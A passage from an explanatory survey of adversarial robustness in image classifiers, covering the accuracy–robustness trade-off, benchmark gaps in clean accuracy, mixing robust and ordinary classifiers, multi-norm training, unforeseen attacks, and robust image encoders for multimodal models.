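Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that common image datasets don't have this conflict. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two images with different labels.

| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
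| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy images, any two images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, so an attacker can't move them to the same point.

Yang and colleagues call data r-separated if the classes are at least 2r apart, and prove that such data always have a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust up to r. It measures the distance from the input to each class and picks the nearest:

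$$g(x) = \arg\min_i \; \mathrm{dist}\big(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big),$$

where 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of all images in class i. If CIFAR-10's classes are 0.212 apart, an image perturbed by 0.031 is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other. The theorem doesn't apply to the task from Tsipras and colleagues, where Gaussian noise has no upper limit and the classes overlap.

The proof is sound, but the measurements are weak evidence that photographs satisfy its assumption, because unrelated points in many dimensions are nearly always far apart in ℓ∞, whatever their labels. A finite sample from the Tsipras task would pass the same test. With 10,000 noisy features, any two inputs in a sample of CIFAR-10's size would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, while twice the attacker's budget is only 0.12. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that perturbations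 of 8/255 could make a horse look like a bird to most people, which suggests that the full classes come closer together than the samples do. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't cover the whole distribution, but argue that close pairs are too rare to matter on these test sets.

### Why an existing classifier may be impossible to learn

Even if the classes are well separated, the classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible image of a class. A learner has only the training images, and a new photograph of a cat may be closer to a training image of a dog than to any training image of a cat.

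Prach and Lampert prove that enough training images would solve this. If some classifier can withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.1, choosing the label of the nearest training image gives 99% robust accuracy against perturbations half that size. But for inputs with 3,072 values, their guarantee requires about 37 × 10³⁰⁷² images. Photographs surely need far fewer, but the constructed example in the same paper shows that some tasks need exponentially many.

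They also found signs of the same difficulty in CIFAR-10. They split the images into 3,072 patterns, ordered by how much each varies across the dataset. When they removed the 512 strongest patterns, only about 2% of the variation remained, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy. The 16 strongest patterns account for 72% of the variation, but a network that used only these reached 43%. When the images contained the 16 strongest patterns and the weak ones beyond the first 512, but none in between, an ordinary network reached 86% accuracy and a robust one 35%. The weak patterns generalise well but are easy to erase, so a robust network has to learn from stronger patterns that generalise less well.

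Robust networks also do much better on their training images than on new ones, and better training can narrow this gap. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to TRADES. Accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, and clean accuracy did not fall. With plain adversarial training, however, dropout slightly reduced robust accuracy. Part of the accuracy loss therefore comes from limited data and imperfect training, but nobody knows how much would remain without those limits.

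### How large the cost is today

Papers on defences usually report the clean accuracy of the robust network but not that of a comparable ordinary network. In July 2026, Bunzel published VanillaBench, which provides this comparison for 186 models from four RobustBench rankings. The table gives mean gaps in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Ranking | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
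|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |

The matched comparison is fairer, since the best ordinary models often have stronger architectures. But 94 of the 184 matches are approximate, because Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary network of exactly the same design and used a related network's instead.

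The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.47 points is probably too high because it seems to include a CIFAR-10 accuracy entered by mistake. Bunzel puts the top robust network on CIFAR-100 20.21 points below its substitute, which implies that the substitute is 95.34% accurate. Bunzel gives exactly the same accuracy for that substitute on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. The 13.96 points from exact matches therefore seem more reliable, although they cover only ten models.

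Even exact matches don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. For instance, about a quarter of the robust models in the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking used extra data, which may have raised their clean accuracy and hidden some of the loss caused by adversarial training. Still, the mean clean accuracy of robust models on ImageNet rose from 62.56% for models published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024.

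### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

A defender can reduce the cost by combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, average the two lists of class probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}, \qquad \tfrac12 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

They first convert the ordinary classifier's output to a probability of 1 for its predicted class and 0 for the rest. Otherwise, extreme confidence could give that classifier more influence, and ordinary classifiers are often extremely confident when an attack has fooled them.

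Suppose α is 0.6. An attack makes the ordinary classifier label a photograph of a cat "dog", while the robust classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.85 and "dog" 0.10. The mixture gives "cat" 0.51 and "dog" 0.46, so its label is still correct. On a clean photograph of a dog, the robust classifier may wrongly give "cat" 0.50 and "dog" 0.35. The ordinary classifier correctly labels the photograph "dog", and so does the mixture, which gives "dog" 0.61 and "cat" 0.30.

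The method works because robust classifiers tend to be more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong on clean images. Bai and colleagues strengthen this tendency by transforming the robust classifier's logits:

1. Rescale the logits for each image to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Add a constant and push small values towards zero.
3. Raise the results to a power, which enlarges big values relative to small ones, and multiply by another constant.

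This requires no further training. Once an attack has produced the perturbed images, searching 512 combinations of the three settings takes less than ten seconds on a laptop.

On CIFAR-100, the mixture's clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than that of the best single robust model, and its robust accuracy was 0.87 points lower. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 95.19%, about 4.3 points below that of the best ordinary classifier, and its robust accuracy was 69.71%.

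Converting the ordinary classifier's output to zeros and ones removes its gradient, which creates a risk of gradient masking, so Bai and colleagues adapted their attacks to get around this. The result also has theoretical support. If the robust classifier gives the correct answer a lead of at least (1 − α)/α under every permitted perturbation, the mixture is right whatever the ordinary classifier predicts. The mixture can therefore gain accuracy on images where the robust classifier is unsure, many of which the robust classifier would probably misclassify under attack anyway.

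### Why robustness may not carry over

Adversarial training controls the loss only for perturbations within the budget used in training. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 53% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, but 16% at twice that budget.

Changing the norm can matter even more. For example, two linear classifiers might each give an input a score of 1, with one spreading its weight evenly over 100 coordinates of the input and the other using only one. The table gives the smallest perturbation that brings each score to zero.

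| Norm | 100 weights of 0.1 | One weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | 10 | 1 |

Spreading the classifier's weight across the inputs makes it ten times easier for an ℓ∞ attacker to fool, because that attacker can change every input at once. It also makes the classifier ten times harder for an ℓ1 attacker to fool, because that attacker's total change is limited. Training against one of these attackers can therefore make a model weaker against the other.

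Rotations and shifts aren't small in any of these norms. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some pixel values by 1, about 32 times the usual ℓ∞ budget, although the picture looks the same. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) examined 21 attacks, starting from an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network. Training against norm-bounded attacks still improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which change the image in other ways. But training against most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-bounded ones.

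Common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, degrade images without an attacker. Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training made networks more accurate on noisy and blurred images but less accurate on images with fog or low contrast. Noise mainly affects fine detail, which an adversarially trained network relies on less. Fog and low contrast also weaken the broad patterns that the network uses instead.

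### Training against several norms

The obvious remedy is to train against several attacks at once. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) describes the main versions. MAX training runs every attack on each image and trains on the perturbed image with the highest loss, while AVG training averages the losses. Multiple steepest descent (MSD) builds a single perturbation, using at each step the norm whose update raises the loss most. Stochastic adversarial training saves computation by picking one attack at random for each image.

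Researchers often score these methods by union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under all the attacks. *S2O* (2026) notes that union accuracy can't exceed the model's accuracy under its worst single norm. It can be lower because different attacks may succeed on different images.

Recent gains in union accuracy are modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks and chooses how to use them for each image. Its union accuracy over ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ was 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it reached 39.65%, compared with 35.84%. *S2O* adds a penalty based on weight statistics to an earlier multi-norm method, and reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 at two sets of perturbation budgets.

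### Perturbations nobody trained for

A defender can't list every attack in advance, so Dai and colleagues tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine kinds of attack, mostly unfamiliar to the models, at 20 strengths each. Besides attacks bounded by the three norms, these included recolouring pixels, moving them slightly, warping the image smoothly, changing its JPEG encoding, and making changes that are small according to LPIPS, which measures visual difference using a network's internal features. They left whole-image rotations and hue shifts out of the ranking because these were much weaker than attacks that move or recolour individual pixels.

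Each score compares a model with a small network trained specifically against the same attack. If that network keeps 60% accuracy and the model keeps 30%, the model scores 50. The best average score over all the attacks was 67.76, for a network trained on three norms with extra data. A network trained only on ℓ2 perturbations, with a million generated images, scored 65.44, and the three-norm method without extra data scored 63.54. More data therefore helped about as much as training on more norms.

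No model scored above 3.30 on its worst attack, so even the best model had only about 3% of the specialist's accuracy there. The scores were low partly because the attacks were strong. The ℓ∞ budgets went up to 0.1, about three times the usual training budget, and the ℓ2 budgets went up to 2.5, five times the usual. But the type of perturbation mattered too, since attacks that warped the image or moved its pixels were the hardest on average.

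Some common advice also did not hold in further tests on networks trained against LPIPS perturbations. Smaller networks were generally more robust to unfamiliar attacks than larger ones. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because the networks became more vulnerable to smooth warping.

### Robust classifiers and human categories

A network that has learned to ignore changes that people ignore might also sort images into categories as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this using generated images on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. They asked people to choose between the two classifiers' answers.

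The four target classifiers matched people's choices only about half the time, which shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. The average over the four had to be about 50%, because the two target classifiers for each image gave opposite answers and any human choice matched exactly one of them. An individual classifier could have done much better. In a simulation where people shared one classifier's preferences, that classifier matched their choices at least 85% of the time.

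The 17 robust models that weren't used to make the images are a better test. Their agreement with individual people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, compared with an average of 81.3% between two people. Models with higher accuracy under PGD didn't agree with people significantly more, though 17 models are too few to rule out a modest relationship. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains predictions only near the training photographs. It doesn't directly teach a network where the boundaries between categories should be in the space between those photographs.

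### Robust encoders in multimodal models

Many models that answer questions about images reuse an existing image encoder, a network that turns an image into lists of numbers that a language model takes as input. The encoder often comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Making the encoder robust might therefore protect every model built on it.

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, fine-tunes CLIP's encoder on attacked images so that each one still matches the text for its correct class. FARE, from Schlarmann and colleagues in 2024, needs no labels. It keeps the new encoder φ's output for an attacked image close to the original encoder φ₀'s output for the clean one, by minimising

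$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \|\varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

Because FARE preserves the original outputs, a language model trained with the old encoder can use the new one without retraining. Schlarmann and colleagues tested both kinds of encoder in two multimodal models, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. Both encoders made attacks through the image much less successful, and FARE generally kept more of the models' performance on clean images.

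A robust image encoder can therefore make the larger model more robust, but only against image perturbations similar to those the encoder was trained on. The language model may still magnify a small change in the encoder's output, so a fair test has to attack the whole system. The encoder's robustness also does not protect against changes to the text.
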